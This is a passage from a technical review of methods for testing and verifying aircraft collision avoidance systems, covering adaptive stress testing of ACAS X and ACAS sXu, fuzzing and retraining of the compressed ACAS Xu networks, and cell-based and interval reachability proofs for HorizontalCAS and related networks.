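The swapped search returned 39 NMAC runs, compared with 28 for ACAS X, and Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that this agreed with earlier Monte Carlo studies. But up to ten runs can come from the same start, and some may be near copies, so the number of starts is a better comparison. If the two systems were equally easy to defeat, a split in starts at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would arise by chance about 5% of the time. This modestly supports ACAS X, but the millions of random encounters are much stronger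 evidence.

The individual encounters are more informative than the counts. In one, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 ft/s. In the TCAS simulation, they received no advisories and passed safely. In the ACAS X simulation, both received advisories to level off, but they were moving too fast to do so before they crossed in altitude. ACAS X then strengthened its advisories in the same direction, which was now wrong, and the aircraft converged again, resulting in an NMAC. Because TCAS issued no advisories, its simulation shows roughly what would have happened with no collision avoidance system, so this is close to a clear case of an NMAC induced by ACAS X.

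In two other examples, ACAS X acted later than TCAS. One involved an aircraft that was turning while it climbed at more than 80 ft/s. In the other, two aircraft started out heading away from each other, turned towards each other and then tightened their turns. The advisories arrived only nine seconds before the NMAC, and the pilots needed five of those seconds to respond. Lee and colleagues attribute late alerts to the design of ACAS X, which waits longer to avoid unnecessary alerts. They also doubt whether the aircraft in the second example could have reached their starting positions in normal flight, which AST cannot check if the start is fixed.

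TCAS's failures tended to involve reversals. In one encounter, two aircraft flew almost straight at each other at nearly the same altitude, and TCAS issued its first advisories just as they crossed in altitude. By the time the pilots responded, each aircraft was moving back towards the other's altitude. TCAS reversed the advisories, and the pilots' response delay caused the same problem again. The aircraft crossed in altitude three times, and the third crossing was an NMAC. ACAS X resolved the encounter by issuing its advisories slightly earlier and then keeping them unchanged. Lee and colleagues suspect that better tracking helped, since both systems have to estimate the intruder's vertical speed from altitude reports rounded to 25 ft.

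ACAS X became the accepted replacement for TCAS in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues write that their results contributed to the case for certifying it.

### Small drones and a different search algorithm

ACAS sXu protects drones, for which a separation of 500 ft would be needlessly large. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, presented in January 2022, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues therefore count a small NMAC only when two aircraft come within 50 ft horizontally and 15 ft vertically. This cylinder is 1/10 as wide and 15% as tall as the usual one, so it has less than 1/600 of the volume.

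The search used proximal policy optimization, a form of deep reinforcement learning, instead of tree search. A neural network learns to choose each disturbance, and training adjusts it in small steps toward higher reward. This network is part of the search, not the collision avoidance system. The idea came from *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which proposed deep reinforcement learning as an alternative to tree search for testing a self-driving car with noisy sensors as it approached a pedestrian crossing.

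Lipkis and colleagues found that the new algorithm performed significantly better than tree search. This is probably because a network can apply what it learned in one state to similar states, while a tree of unrelated seeds has to learn each branch separately. The researchers varied the aircraft's dynamics and coordination, and found AST very effective at producing small NMACs. Ordinary Monte Carlo tests of such a system often need an expert to direct them towards likely failures, which is a drawback in an independent evaluation meant to find problems nobody has foreseen.

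### What a run on the compressed networks would involve

The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues lists applications of AST to collision avoidance, flight management, autonomous driving and language models, but mentions the compressed networks only as a subject for formal verification. AST can test neural controllers. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied it to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The method is still used elsewhere, for example in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

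In some respects the 45 networks would be easier to test than ACAS X was. NASA's open-source AST package, AdaStress, connects to a user's simulator through a standard interface. Each second, the simulator would choose a network, take its best-scored advisory and move both aircraft. Nothing in this loop is hidden, so the search could choose the disturbances directly and adjust them by small amounts instead of drawing seeds. If both aircraft stay at the same altitude, the miss distance is purely horizontal, so a smaller distance always means the run came closer to an NMAC.

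Deciding what to count as a disturbance is harder. In the reachability studies of these networks, the intruder flies straight and nothing is random, so the starting state determines the whole encounter. Bak and Tran, for example, specify a counterexample by its starting distance, angles and speeds, and anyone with the networks can replay it from those numbers. If AST held the starting state fixed here, as Lee and colleagues did, it would have nothing to control and every simulation would be the same.

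The search could choose the starting state instead, but it would then make only one decision, and the tree would be one level deep. Lee and colleagues prefer reinforcement learning to general-purpose optimization because it exploits the sequence of events in a run, and this advantage disappears when there is only one choice to make. If all starting states are equally likely, the logarithm is also the same for every run, and the reward reduces to the miss distance, which any optimizer can minimize. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (2024) does this with a language model that proposes small changes to the ownship's speed and the intruder's two position coordinates and direction. Fuzz testing, which mutates earlier test cases, is another way to search the starting states.

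AST becomes useful once the intruder may manoeuvre. Even if the intruder could only turn left, turn right or fly straight in each second, a 50-second encounter would have 3⁵⁰, or about 7 · 10²³, possible paths from a single start, and reachability analysis would have to enclose them all. After ten seconds, an intruder that flies at 700 ft/s and may turn at up to 3 degrees per second in either direction can be anywhere in a region about 3,600 ft wide, while the NMAC cylinder is 1,000 ft wide. Many starting regions would then fail to be certified, often because the intruder really could hit the ownship if it were flown to do so. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) aims to show that the networks prevent NMACs from every initial state. That aim could not be met with such an intruder, so it becomes more useful to ask how likely the intruder is to manoeuvre into an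 NMAC.

The answer would depend on the disturbance model. The analyst could take the intruder's manoeuvres from the Lincoln Laboratory encounter model, or follow the designers of ACAS X, who, according to Katz and colleagues, assumed random accelerations with a normal distribution around zero. If aₜ is the intruder's sideways acceleration in second t and σ is its standard deviation, the log-probability of a run is

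−(a₁² + a₂² + … + a_T²) / 2σ² + a constant that depends on σ and the length of the run

For runs of equal length, the most likely NMAC is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squared accelerations, so AST would search for the gentlest manoeuvre that causes an NMAC despite the networks' advisories. An NMAC that occurs without any manoeuvre is a counterexample of the kind that Bak and Tran found, whereas one that requires a violent last-second turn can hardly be attributed to the networks.

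A differential run could separate the networks' own mistakes from encounters that were impossible to resolve. With the original table as the baseline, it would look for NMACs that the compression caused, which the developers' totals do not identify. The table may be hard to obtain. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) uses open-source substitutes because some ACAS X systems were not publicly available. Without the table, the baseline could be an ownship that ignores every advisory and flies straight on. The search would then look for NMACs that the networks induce.

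AST could also test the certificates that reachability analysis produces. A region certified as safe for an intruder flying straight may remain safe when the intruder turns a good deal, or it may become unsafe when the intruder deviates by a degree. AST could start inside such a region and search for intruder manoeuvres that cause an NMAC. Each one it found would put an upper limit on the safety margin, but if it found none, the margin would remain unknown.

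## Fuzz testing of neural ACAS Xu controllers

A fuzzer tests software by making small random changes to inputs it has already tried and running the software again to see whether it crashes. For a collision avoidance controller, the input is the starting state of an encounter, and the fuzzer looks for collisions instead of software crashes. Researchers have run several fuzzers on the compressed networks.

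Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) designed the first, MDPFuzz, for any controller that makes a sequence of decisions, and tested it on two self-driving models, a walking robot and a cooperative game as well as ACAS Xu. It uses only the states that a run passes through and the run's total reward, not the networks' weights. It changes only the starting state, because an aircraft cannot jump to a new position mid-encounter.

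MDPFuzz counts only collisions as failures because controllers recover from most odd decisions. When Pang and colleagues forced a simulated car's steering hard left or right in half the frames, only 11.5% of the runs ended in a collision.

### How MDPFuzz chooses starting states

MDPFuzz first spends two hours filling a pool with random starting states. Fuzzing researchers call these seeds, but they have nothing to do with the random-number seeds in AST. For the next 12 hours, it repeats four steps:

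1. Pick a start from the pool, favouring those with high sensitivity.
2. Change it slightly and simulate the encounter from the new start.
3. If the encounter ends in a collision, record the new start as a crash.
4. Otherwise, add the new start to the pool if its total reward is lower than the original's, or if its sequence of states is unfamiliar.

A low total reward suggests that the controller came close to failing, so small changes to the starting state may produce a collision. A starting state that leads to a collision does not enter the pool, but the state it was mutated from stays there. The fuzzer can therefore mutate that state again and record many nearly identical collisions.

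Sensitivity measures how much a small nudge to the start changes the result. If a nudge Δ changes the total reward from r to r′, then

sensitivity = |r − r′| / ‖Δ‖

and the chance of picking a start is proportional to its sensitivity. Suppose that nudges of size 1 change the reward from 30 to 29.5 for one start and from 30 to 20 for another. The sensitivities are 0.5 and 10, so the fuzzer picks the second start 20 times as often. In ACAS Xu, sensitivity should be high where a slight shift in the intruder's position switches the first advisory from left to right, because the rest of the encounter then unfolds differently. Each estimate costs one extra simulated encounter.

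To judge whether a run is familiar, MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier runs covered the states it passes through. The score of a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … is

p(s₀) · [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] · [p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁)] · …

where p(s) is the density of earlier runs around state s, and p(s, s′) is the density of earlier steps from s to s′. Each ratio is the density of the next state given the current one. The formula assumes that the next state depends on nothing but the current one, so for ACAS Xu the state has to include the previous advisory. A run is unfamiliar if its score is below 0.01.

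The densities come from two Gaussian mixture models, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. Each is a weighted sum of ten bell-shaped curves whose centres, widths and weights approximate the data. After each unfamiliar run, MDPFuzz shifts both mixtures slightly towards it. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a run scores 0.008 and enters the pool, and the update raises the score of that region to 0.048, so similar runs no longer count as unfamiliar.

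Using the mixtures is much faster than comparing runs directly. In the driving simulator, comparing a new run with 1,000 stored runs took 54 seconds, while using the mixtures took a quarter of a second however many runs were stored.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

Pang and colleagues tested the set of 45 networks. They varied the initial positions and speeds of both aircraft, kept all speeds below 1,100 ft/s, and simulated 100 steps per encounter. They counted any collision between the two aircraft as a crash.

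They do not say how close the aircraft had to come for the simulator to register a collision, so a crash may not be the same as an NMAC. They also do not say how the intruder moved. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) reviewed the code for *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* and mention randomness only in the driving and walking simulations, so the intruder probably followed a fixed rule, such as flying straight.

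Mazouni and Gotlieb also count four numbers in each ACAS Xu test input. They do not list them, but the four could be the two aircraft's speeds and the two coordinates of the intruder's relative horizontal position, which would leave out altitude. If both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, τ was always zero and only five of the 45 networks ran. The code archived in Pang (2022), *Qi-Pang/MDPFuzz*, should settle these points, although Mazouni and Gotlieb found that it differs from the MDPFuzz paper in several other respects.

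In 12 hours, MDPFuzz simulated ACAS Xu encounters from 161,628 mutated starting states and found 136 crashes, about one in every 1,200. It found between 80 and 164 crashes on each of the other four models. The fuzzer repeatedly searches near encounters that went badly, so the ACAS Xu crash rate does not estimate how often the networks fail in ordinary traffic.

### Guided and unguided fuzzing

Pang and colleagues also ran the fuzzer without the density score, so that a new start entered the pool only if it lowered the reward. On ACAS Xu, the two versions performed about equally well for the first four hours. The version without density then found almost nothing new and soon stopped, while the full version found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight hours. Pang and colleagues say the version without density ran out of starts, which is puzzling because their published algorithm never removes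 a start from the pool.

Mazouni and Gotlieb checked this result in two ways. They first ran the original code, with corrections, three times per model. For ACAS Xu, the code used five bell curves instead of ten and a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.01, so they restored the published values. It also lacked a version without density, so they made one by disabling everything related to density.

This simpler fuzzer found more crashes than MDPFuzz on ACAS Xu, and in less than six hours it ran as many encounters as MDPFuzz ran in 12. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that Pang and colleagues had left the density calculation running in their simpler version and ignored its result, which would have slowed that version down.

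They then rewrote both fuzzers from the published description and added plain random testing, which the original study lacked. Each method ran 5,000 encounters, which for the fuzzers included 1,000 random ones to fill their pools, and each ACAS Xu experiment was repeated five times. Both fuzzers found more crashes than random testing. The fuzzer without density found 175% more crashes than MDPFuzz, though its results varied widely between repetitions. Changing the number of curves, the threshold and the update weight made little difference.

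One likely reason for this gap is that the density score is erratic. A run of 100 states has 99 steps, so the formula multiplies 99 ratios. If every ratio is 1.1, the product is about 12,500, and if every ratio is 0.9, it is about 0.00003. Mazouni and Gotlieb observed that most scores were either close to zero or infinite, so the score is a poor measure of how familiar a run is. Speed cannot explain the gap, because both fuzzers ran the same number of encounters.

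Another likely reason is that most unfamiliar encounters are harmless. In much of the state space, the aircraft are far apart or flying away from each other, and a fuzzer that favours unfamiliar runs spends part of its budget there.

A different measure of novelty may work better. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CureFuzz, a fuzzer that measures novelty with two small neural networks, separate from the ones under test. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on states the fuzzer has already visited. Its predictions are poor on unfamiliar states, so CureFuzz uses the average squared prediction error over a run as the run's novelty. It prefers starts that lead to high novelty, a low reward, and a final state that changes a lot after a small change to the start.

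He et al. tested the same ACAS Xu networks with Pang's mutation code and speed limit. They ran each method five times, for 12 hours each time. To count distinct crashes, they divided the range of each variable into 100 intervals and counted the cells of the resulting grid that contained at least one crash.

| Method | Crashes | Distinct crashes |
|---|---|---|
| CureFuzz | 268 | 17 |
| MDPFuzz | 183 | 9 |
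| G-Model (a generative model proposes new starts) | 138 | 6.6 |
| CureFuzz without the novelty measure | 46 | 7.8 |

Even on this fine grid, CureFuzz's 268 crashes fall into only 17 cells, or about 16 crashes per cell, and MDPFuzz's fall into 9, or about 20 per cell. Most of the crashes are near copies, so the crash count greatly overstates the number of different problems. The extra crashes the simpler fuzzer found in the replication may also be near copies. Mazouni and Gotlieb counted only total crashes, although their plots suggest each method found some ACAS Xu crashes that the others missed.

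CureFuzz found over 80% fewer crashes without its novelty measure, whereas MDPFuzz did better without its density measure. These results are compatible because the two fuzzers measure and use novelty differently. In CureFuzz, novelty affects which start the fuzzer picks next, while in MDPFuzz it only affects which starts enter the pool. CureFuzz's lead over MDPFuzz may also be partly due to speed, since its own calculations took 0.005 seconds per run, compared with 0.231 for MDPFuzz. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods with random testing, but not on ACAS Xu.

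None of these searches covered much of the state space. On a grid with only five intervals per variable, CureFuzz reached 11% of the cells and MDPFuzz reached 5.3%. Some of the other cells may be impossible to reach.

### Crashes that no advisory could avoid

A crash shows a fault in the controller only if a different sequence of advisories would have prevented it. Suppose the ownship flies at 800 ft/s and the intruder flies straight at it at 700 ft/s, at the same altitude. A strong turn takes almost five seconds to move the ownship 500 ft sideways, during which the gap shrinks by about 7,300 ft. If the intruder starts closer than that, every sequence of advisories ends in an NMAC.

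A fuzzer tends to drift towards such starts because moving the intruder closer easily lowers the reward and MDPFuzz, unlike AST, does not penalise contrived encounters. It requires only that the start is within the permitted range and is not already a collision.

Pang and colleagues state that optimal actions would have avoided the collisions they found. They observed that in many of the crashes the two aircraft started on a collision course, so the networks failed to resolve a conflict rather than causing one. They also published three encounters in which the aircraft collide under the original networks but not under retrained ones. Those three crashes were therefore avoidable, provided that the retrained networks were limited to the same five advisories.

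To retrain the networks, Pang and colleagues labelled the crash sequences by hand with actions that would avoid the collision. The sequences contained 13,600 frames, equal to 136 runs of 100 frames, and they added the same number of frames from random encounters. A new 12-hour search found 29 crashes, compared with 139 before retraining. The average reward over 3,000 ordinary encounters barely changed, from 30.73 to 30.74. Using the same method, He and colleagues retrained the networks on CureFuzz's crashes. CureFuzz then found 55 crashes, compared with an average of 268 before.

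These reductions are the best evidence that most of the crashes were avoidable. Retraining cannot prevent a crash from a start that no advisory can resolve, so the second search should have found such starts about as easily as the first. So probably no more than about 29 of the original 139 crashes, or a fifth, were unavoidable, and the CureFuzz figures also give about a fifth. This limit is rough because the retrained networks produce different rewards, which lead the fuzzer to different starts. The crashes that remained after retraining may have been unavoidable, or retraining may not have fixed the faults that caused them.

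Pang and colleagues also found that neuron activations in crash runs differ clearly from those in normal runs, and they interpret this as abnormal logic inside the networks. But the aircraft come very close in every crash run, so the networks receive inputs they rarely receive otherwise. The activations would probably differ even if every advisory were the best one available.

An analyst could test whether each crash was avoidable by rerunning it twice, once with the ownship in a constant strong left turn and once in a constant strong right turn. If the ownship stays clear in either run, the crash was avoidable. For 136 crashes this takes 272 runs, compared with 161,628 in the original search. If both turns fail, a more complicated sequence of advisories might still work, so the analyst would have to search further before concluding that the networks were not at fault. Neither Mazouni and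 Gotlieb nor He and colleagues report such a test, so a fuzzer that found more crashes than another may have produced more encounters that no controller could have resolved.

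## Reachability on the smaller HorizontalCAS and ACAS sXu networks

Unlike fuzzing, proving safety requires accounting for every advisory the networks could give and every place the aircraft could go next. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) describe a general way to do this in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, and they applied it to aircraft in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They analysed HorizontalCAS rather than the 45 compressed networks.

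### From cell to cell

The method divides the state space into small boxes called cells. In HorizontalCAS, a cell is a rectangle of intruder positions combined with a one-degree range of relative heading. For each cell c, a network verifier checks whether each of the five advisories could have the best score anywhere in the cell. Those that could form the list A(c). The rest of the analysis uses these lists instead of the network. It over-approximates the network's behavior by assuming that any advisory in A(c) could be issued at any point in the cell.

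The lists must be complete, because one missing advisory could make the analysis miss a path to a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer compared three ways of compiling them for a simpler problem, a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With 341,523 cells, testing 100 random points in each found all but one of the 344,127 possible combinations of cell and action. The verifier ReluVal found them all in 73 seconds, while Reluplex took 16 hours.

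The next step is to bound the motion. For each cell and each advisory on its list, the analysis computes a box R(c, a) that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later. It then marks every cell that this box touches. If R_t is the set of cells marked after t seconds,

R_t+1 = all cells that touch R(c, a), for some c in R_t and some a in A(c)

The box is always somewhat too large. For instance, when the ownship turns, the intruder's position relative to its nose rotates. A 100 ft square rotated by 3.5 degrees needs an upright square about 106 ft wide to contain it, and that square overlaps between four and nine cells of the original size. The analysis counts all of those cells as reachable in full.

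The analysis stops when it marks a cell in the NMAC region or when the marked set stops changing. If it marks a cell in the NMAC region, the published algorithm returns "Unsafe", which here means only "not proved safe". If the marked set stops changing, further steps would give the same set, so the proof holds for any length of time.

### Two cells by hand

Suppose only the sideways distance y between the aircraft matters, and an NMAC means y is below 500 ft. Each second, y grows by 100 ft under a turn advisory and shrinks by 50 ft under a clear-of-conflict advisory. Cell A covers 500 to 700 ft, and cell B covers 700 ft and above. The network, invented for this example, advises a turn whenever y is below 760 ft.

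The verifier finds that only a turn is possible in A, while both advisories are possible in B. The encounter starts in B. Under clear of conflict, B becomes 650 ft and up, which touches A, so both cells are reachable after one second. From A, the turn leads to 600 to 800 ft, which touches only A and B. The set of reachable cells has stopped changing, and the system is certified safe.

The certificate guarantees only 500 ft, because all of A counts as reachable. The real system never comes below 710 ft, because it issues a clear-of-conflict advisory only at 760 ft or more.

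Now suppose the network advises a turn only below 690 ft. The real system is still safe, with a minimum of 640 ft. But both advisories are now possible in A, and clear of conflict takes A to 450 to 650 ft, which overlaps the NMAC region, so the result is "not proved safe". Splitting A at 600 ft, which gives three cells instead of two, is enough to prove safety with the same network and motion. In the lower half only a turn is possible, and in the upper half clear of conflict leads no lower than 550 ft.

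### The HorizontalCAS proof

HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of τ. Each has five hidden layers of 25 neurons, with 2,830 weights and constants in total, about a fifth as many as one of the compressed networks. They cover intruders up to 50,000 ft away and match their table's advisory in 97.9% of states. In the 2019 study, the ownship flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. For the proof, Julian and Kochenderfer used networks that take the intruder's position as distances ahead and to the side, because using range and bearing gives much looser bounds on the motion.

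The analysis used 74.1 million cells, with smaller cells near the NMAC region and in the areas leading to it. Checking five advisories in every cell for all 40 networks took 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours, or about 18,000 queries per second on one processor.

The analysis replaces exact turns with bands of turn rates whose width depends on a parameter δ. These bands are much narrower than the ones the designers assumed when they computed the table:

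| | Turn rate when computing the table (degrees per second) | Turn rate in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | up to 1.5 either way | up to δ either way |
| Weak turn | 1 to 2 | 1.5 ± δ |
| Strong turn | 2 to 4 | 3.5 ± δ |
| Intruder | up to 1 either way | up to δ either way |

The narrowing is unavoidable, because the table may allow a collision that is sufficiently improbable, whereas reachability analysis counts every possible collision, however improbable. The band for the strong turn is centred on 3.5 degrees per second and the design range on 3, so the proof assumes a sharper turn by the ownship than the average one used to build the table.

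The initial set contains every cell at τ = 80 seconds. An intruder may therefore start directly above or below the ownship, provided the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for 80 seconds. At every later step, the analysis adds the cells at the edge of sensor range to allow for intruders that come into range with less than 80 seconds left.

With δ = 0, the ownship turns at exact rates and the intruder flies straight. By the time τ reaches zero, the networks have made a region around the ownship unreachable for any intruder. The reachable set settles 115 seconds later, still without an NMAC. This proves that HorizontalCAS is safe under this model, with a separation of at least 1,046 ft.

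That is more than twice the required 500 ft, but with a slightly larger δ the analysis reached an NMAC. Julian and Kochenderfer changed the controller rather than trying smaller cells. They lowered the penalty for an alert in the decision process and trained new networks on the resulting table. The new networks alert in a larger region, and so more often, and the analysis certified them up to δ = 0.2.

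An intruder that turned at 0.2 degrees per second for the full 80 seconds would change its heading by 16 degrees and end up about 2,000 ft to the side of its original path. This is a meaningful departure from straight flight, but the turn rate is only a fifth of what the designers allowed the intruder.

Julian and Kochenderfer also asked how late the system could start alerting. They removed from the initial set every intruder inside the circle

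(x − vt)² + y² ≤ (vt + d)²

where x and y are the intruder's distances ahead and to the side, v is the ownship's speed and d is 2,000 ft. An intruder outside the circle, flying no faster than the ownship, cannot come within d after t seconds if the ownship flies straight. With t = 20 the circle extends 10,000 ft ahead, and the analysis reached an NMAC. With t = 24 it extends 11,600 ft ahead, and the system was certified. So HorizontalCAS can safely ignore an intruder until it reaches the larger circle, for example while dealing with another one.

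### Equal speeds, sensor error and pilot delay

The proof failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute this to over-approximation, which let the intruder drift closer in the analysis than it could in reality. Slow relative motion makes this worse. If two aircraft fly side by side at the same speed, their relative position doesn't change, but the computed box extends slightly beyond its cell, so the analysis marks the neighbouring cell as reachable too. A second later it can mark that cell's neighbour. The valley car had a similar problem at low speeds, where a cell could appear in its own reachable set. The remedy in that case was to keep splitting such cells.

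According to Christensen and colleagues, the released code sets both speeds to 200 ft/s. The 2019 certificate does not cover equal speeds, so it does not apply to the code as released. Bak and Tran later repeated the 200 and 185 ft/s case on the larger compressed networks, using a different method.

To model sensor error, Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged each cell by 5% of its distance from the ownship before using ReluVal to find the advisories the network could give there. For an intruder 10,000 ft away, the position could be off by 500 ft. ReluVal took about a hundred times as long as it had without sensor error, and the analysis did not prove the system safe. Many cells now allowed both strong left and strong right, whatever the previous advisory, so the analysis could alternate between them until the aircraft met. This would happen in flight only if the error kept changing in the most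 harmful way, and the analysis does not estimate how likely that is. They suggest penalising reversals more heavily, or blocking repeated ones with an online cost.

They tested pilot delay only on VerticalCAS, a companion system that commands climbs and descents. With a three-second delay, VerticalCAS could keep reversing its advisories until an NMAC occurred. After adding a rule against a second reversal, they could again prove the system safe.

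### Collisions between the checked seconds

The method computes where the aircraft can be only at whole seconds. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière and colleagues object that it is therefore not totally sound, because two aircraft could be far enough apart at two consecutive checks and still have an NMAC between them. Their own analysis encloses the motion over the whole second. They also object that the cell method explores the entire state space, including states that no encounter can reach.

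The first objection is correct in principle, but at these speeds it makes little difference. The intruder can move at most 200 + 185 = 385 ft relative to the ownship in one second, and even during a strong turn this relative path is within about 2 ft of a straight line. If both ends of a 385 ft line are at least 1,046 ft from the ownship, every point on it is at least

√(1,046² − 192.5²) ≈ 1,028 ft

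away. So if the 1,046 ft holds at every check after the aircraft lose vertical separation, the certificate for δ = 0 survives. In general, about 540 ft at the checks is enough to exclude an NMAC between them. For the retrained networks at δ = 0.2, Julian and Kochenderfer report no separation, so a doubt remains if it lies between 500 and 540 ft.

The objection becomes serious at higher speeds. The compressed networks have to handle closing speeds of up to 2,400 ft/s, at which an intruder can cross the 1,000 ft NMAC region in less than half a second. Checking once a second could miss such a collision, and Bak and Tran also check only once a second.

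### ACAS sXu: imperfect networks in a safe loop

*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020) applies the cell method to networks trained on an early ACAS sXu table. The 50 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and ten values of τ, each have five hidden layers of 30 neurons. Unlike the HorizontalCAS networks, they take both aircraft's speeds as inputs. They match the table in 94.4% of states. An NMAC still means a horizontal separation below 500 ft, because the aim is to prevent collisions between a drone and a manned or large unmanned aircraft.

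Irfan and colleagues first tested the networks in isolation. A network is locally robust around a state if small changes to the state leave its advisory unchanged. Each network had more than 810,000 training points, too many to check one by one, so they grouped neighbouring points with the same advisory into boxes, typically about 70,000 per network. They used the verifier Marabou to check whether the network gave that advisory everywhere in the box. If it didn't, they split the box and checked the pieces, stopping when the pieces were 5% as wide as the full range of each variable. They then measured what share of the volume passed.

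They sampled about 1% of the boxes for 45 of the networks, leaving out five that only had to learn clear of conflict. The median network was robust in 99.66% of the sampled volume, and 41 of the 45 were above 95%. The worst reached 67%. These percentages may be too low, because a small piece counts as failed even if the wrong advisory appears at a single point in it. They may also be too high, because the boxes leave out the gaps between groups of points, where the advisory changes and a network is most likely to be wrong.

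For the closed loop, Irfan and colleagues set the ownship's speed to 186 ft/s and the intruder's to 142 ft/s. Their first analysis, with 6.86 million cells, was inconclusive. When they increased the number of cells to 34.6 million and changed nothing else, they proved that no NMAC was reachable. The first analysis was therefore inconclusive because of the coarse grid, not the networks.

A network can be certified in closed loop without being locally robust because one poor advisory rarely determines the outcome of an encounter. The network issues another advisory a second later, when the aircraft have moved only a few hundred feet relative to each other. Robustness does not guarantee safety either, since a robust network could consistently give the same bad advisory.

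They ran the same analysis on the original table, with nearest-point lookup. The figures below are the minimum separations, in feet, that the analysis could prove. "From any altitude" means the intruder may start above or below the ownship, with 100 seconds until they lose vertical separation. In the other two columns, the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout and start at maximum range.

| δ (degrees per second) | Table, from any altitude | Networks, from any altitude | Table, same altitude | Networks, same altitude |
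|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 781 | 1,000 | 2,756 | 2,601 |
| 0.1 | 410 | 819 | 1,789 | 2,545 |
| 0.2 | 280 | 475 | 1,778 | 2,438 |
| 0.3 | not reported | not reported | 541 | 993 |
| 0.4 | not reported | not reported | 485 | 922 |
| 0.5 | not reported | not reported | 460 | 820 |

Values below 500 ft mean that the analysis did not prove safety. In every case where it certified the table, it also certified the networks, and Irfan and colleagues conclude that the compression does not degrade safety. That is reasonable for what they tested, but the figures are lower bounds, so a higher figure need not mean a larger real separation. The over-approximation may be looser for the table, whose advisories change in jumps.

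The model again sets strong turns at 3.5 ± δ degrees per second, although a strong advisory in ACAS sXu means 3 degrees per second. Only the last row's range includes that rate, as its lower limit. In that row, the networks are certified with a separation of 820 ft and the table is not certified, so it is better evidence for the networks than the rows above it, which have larger separations.

The proof also covers only one of the 72 speed pairs in the table, which has six ownship speeds and twelve intruder speeds. In the tested pair the ownship is faster, as it was in the HorizontalCAS proof. A drone will often be the slower aircraft, since the table's maximum speed is 472 ft/s for the ownship and 1,200 ft/s for the intruder. The analysis could be repeated for other pairs.

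### A backup table for the networks' errors

Another way to deal with a network's errors is to find them all and store the correct advisories. Christensen and colleagues did this for HorizontalCAS in 2026. They trained 40 new networks, ran them on every grid point of the table, and put each state with a wrong advisory into a small backup table, which they call a safety net. In flight, the system checks the backup table first and runs the network only if the state is not there.

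On average, the networks were right in 99.65% of states, with about 7,500 errors in some 2.2 million states. The networks and the backup table take up 4.76 MiB. Christensen and colleagues suspect that many of the errors come from the two angles. Bearings of −180° and 180° are the same direction, but the networks receive them as inputs at opposite ends of the range. Using the sine and cosine of each angle as inputs instead should remove this break, but they have not yet tried it.

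The guarantee holds only at the grid points, so the system rounds every real state to the nearest one. Christensen and colleagues review an earlier safety net for ACAS Xu that avoided this by using verifiers to check whole boxes of states, much as the cell method does. That safety net used 304,000 boxes and covered only τ = 0 and one pair of speeds.

The 2026 networks also learned only which advisory is best, not each advisory's score. This made them more accurate, but it means the system cannot average scores over several possible states the way ACAS Xu does.

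The repair makes the networks agree with the table, so the aircraft is only as safe as the table. The repair might also make safety harder to prove. In the ACAS sXu analysis, the proved separation was smaller for the table than for the networks in every comparison but one, so making the networks match the table everywhere could lower the separation that the cell method can certify.

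## Interval reachability from the edge of sensor range

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), Clavière, Asselin, Garion and Pagetti tried to prove that five of the larger compressed networks, the ones for aircraft at the same altitude, prevent collisions. Their analysis starts when the ownship first detects the intruder and follows the encounter forward, instead of covering the entire state space as the cell method does. It certified about 90% of the starting states and left the rest undecided.

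### One second of the analysis

The analysis encloses a set of states in a box, which gives a range for each coordinate of the intruder's position, for its relative heading and for the speeds of both aircraft. Each box also includes the advisory the ownship is following.

Clavière and colleagues move a box forward by one second using validated simulation, a form of numerical integration with guaranteed error bounds. It first finds a box that the aircraft cannot leave during that second, and then a tighter box for the end of that second. If the first box does not overlap the NMAC region, no NMAC can occur between one advisory and the next.

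ReluVal, the verifier that Julian and Kochenderfer used, then bounds the network's five scores over the box. Simple interval arithmetic would give very loose bounds because it ignores that many quantities inside a network depend on the same inputs. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but subtracting the two intervals gives a range from −1 to 1. ReluVal uses symbolic intervals, which keep the bounds as formulas in the inputs for as long as possible so that terms like these cancel.

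Suppose ReluVal finds that strong left scores between 0.1 and 0.3, weak left between 0.2 and 0.5, and every other advisory above 0.6. Either left turn could have the lowest score, so the analysis starts a branch for each. An advisory takes effect one second after the network receives its inputs, to allow time for the controller to compute it. Both branches therefore begin with the same box and separate only during the following second.

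If every box allowed all five advisories, there would be nearly 10 million branches after ten seconds. To prevent this, Clavière and colleagues keep at most five boxes. When there are more, the software finds the two boxes with the same advisory whose centres are closest, and replaces them with the smallest box that contains both. It repeats this until five remain. It never merges boxes with different advisories, because the ownship's next movement depends on the advisory.

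### False alarms from boxes and merging

Both the boxes and the merging add unreachable states, and one of these in the NMAC region is enough to cause a false alarm.

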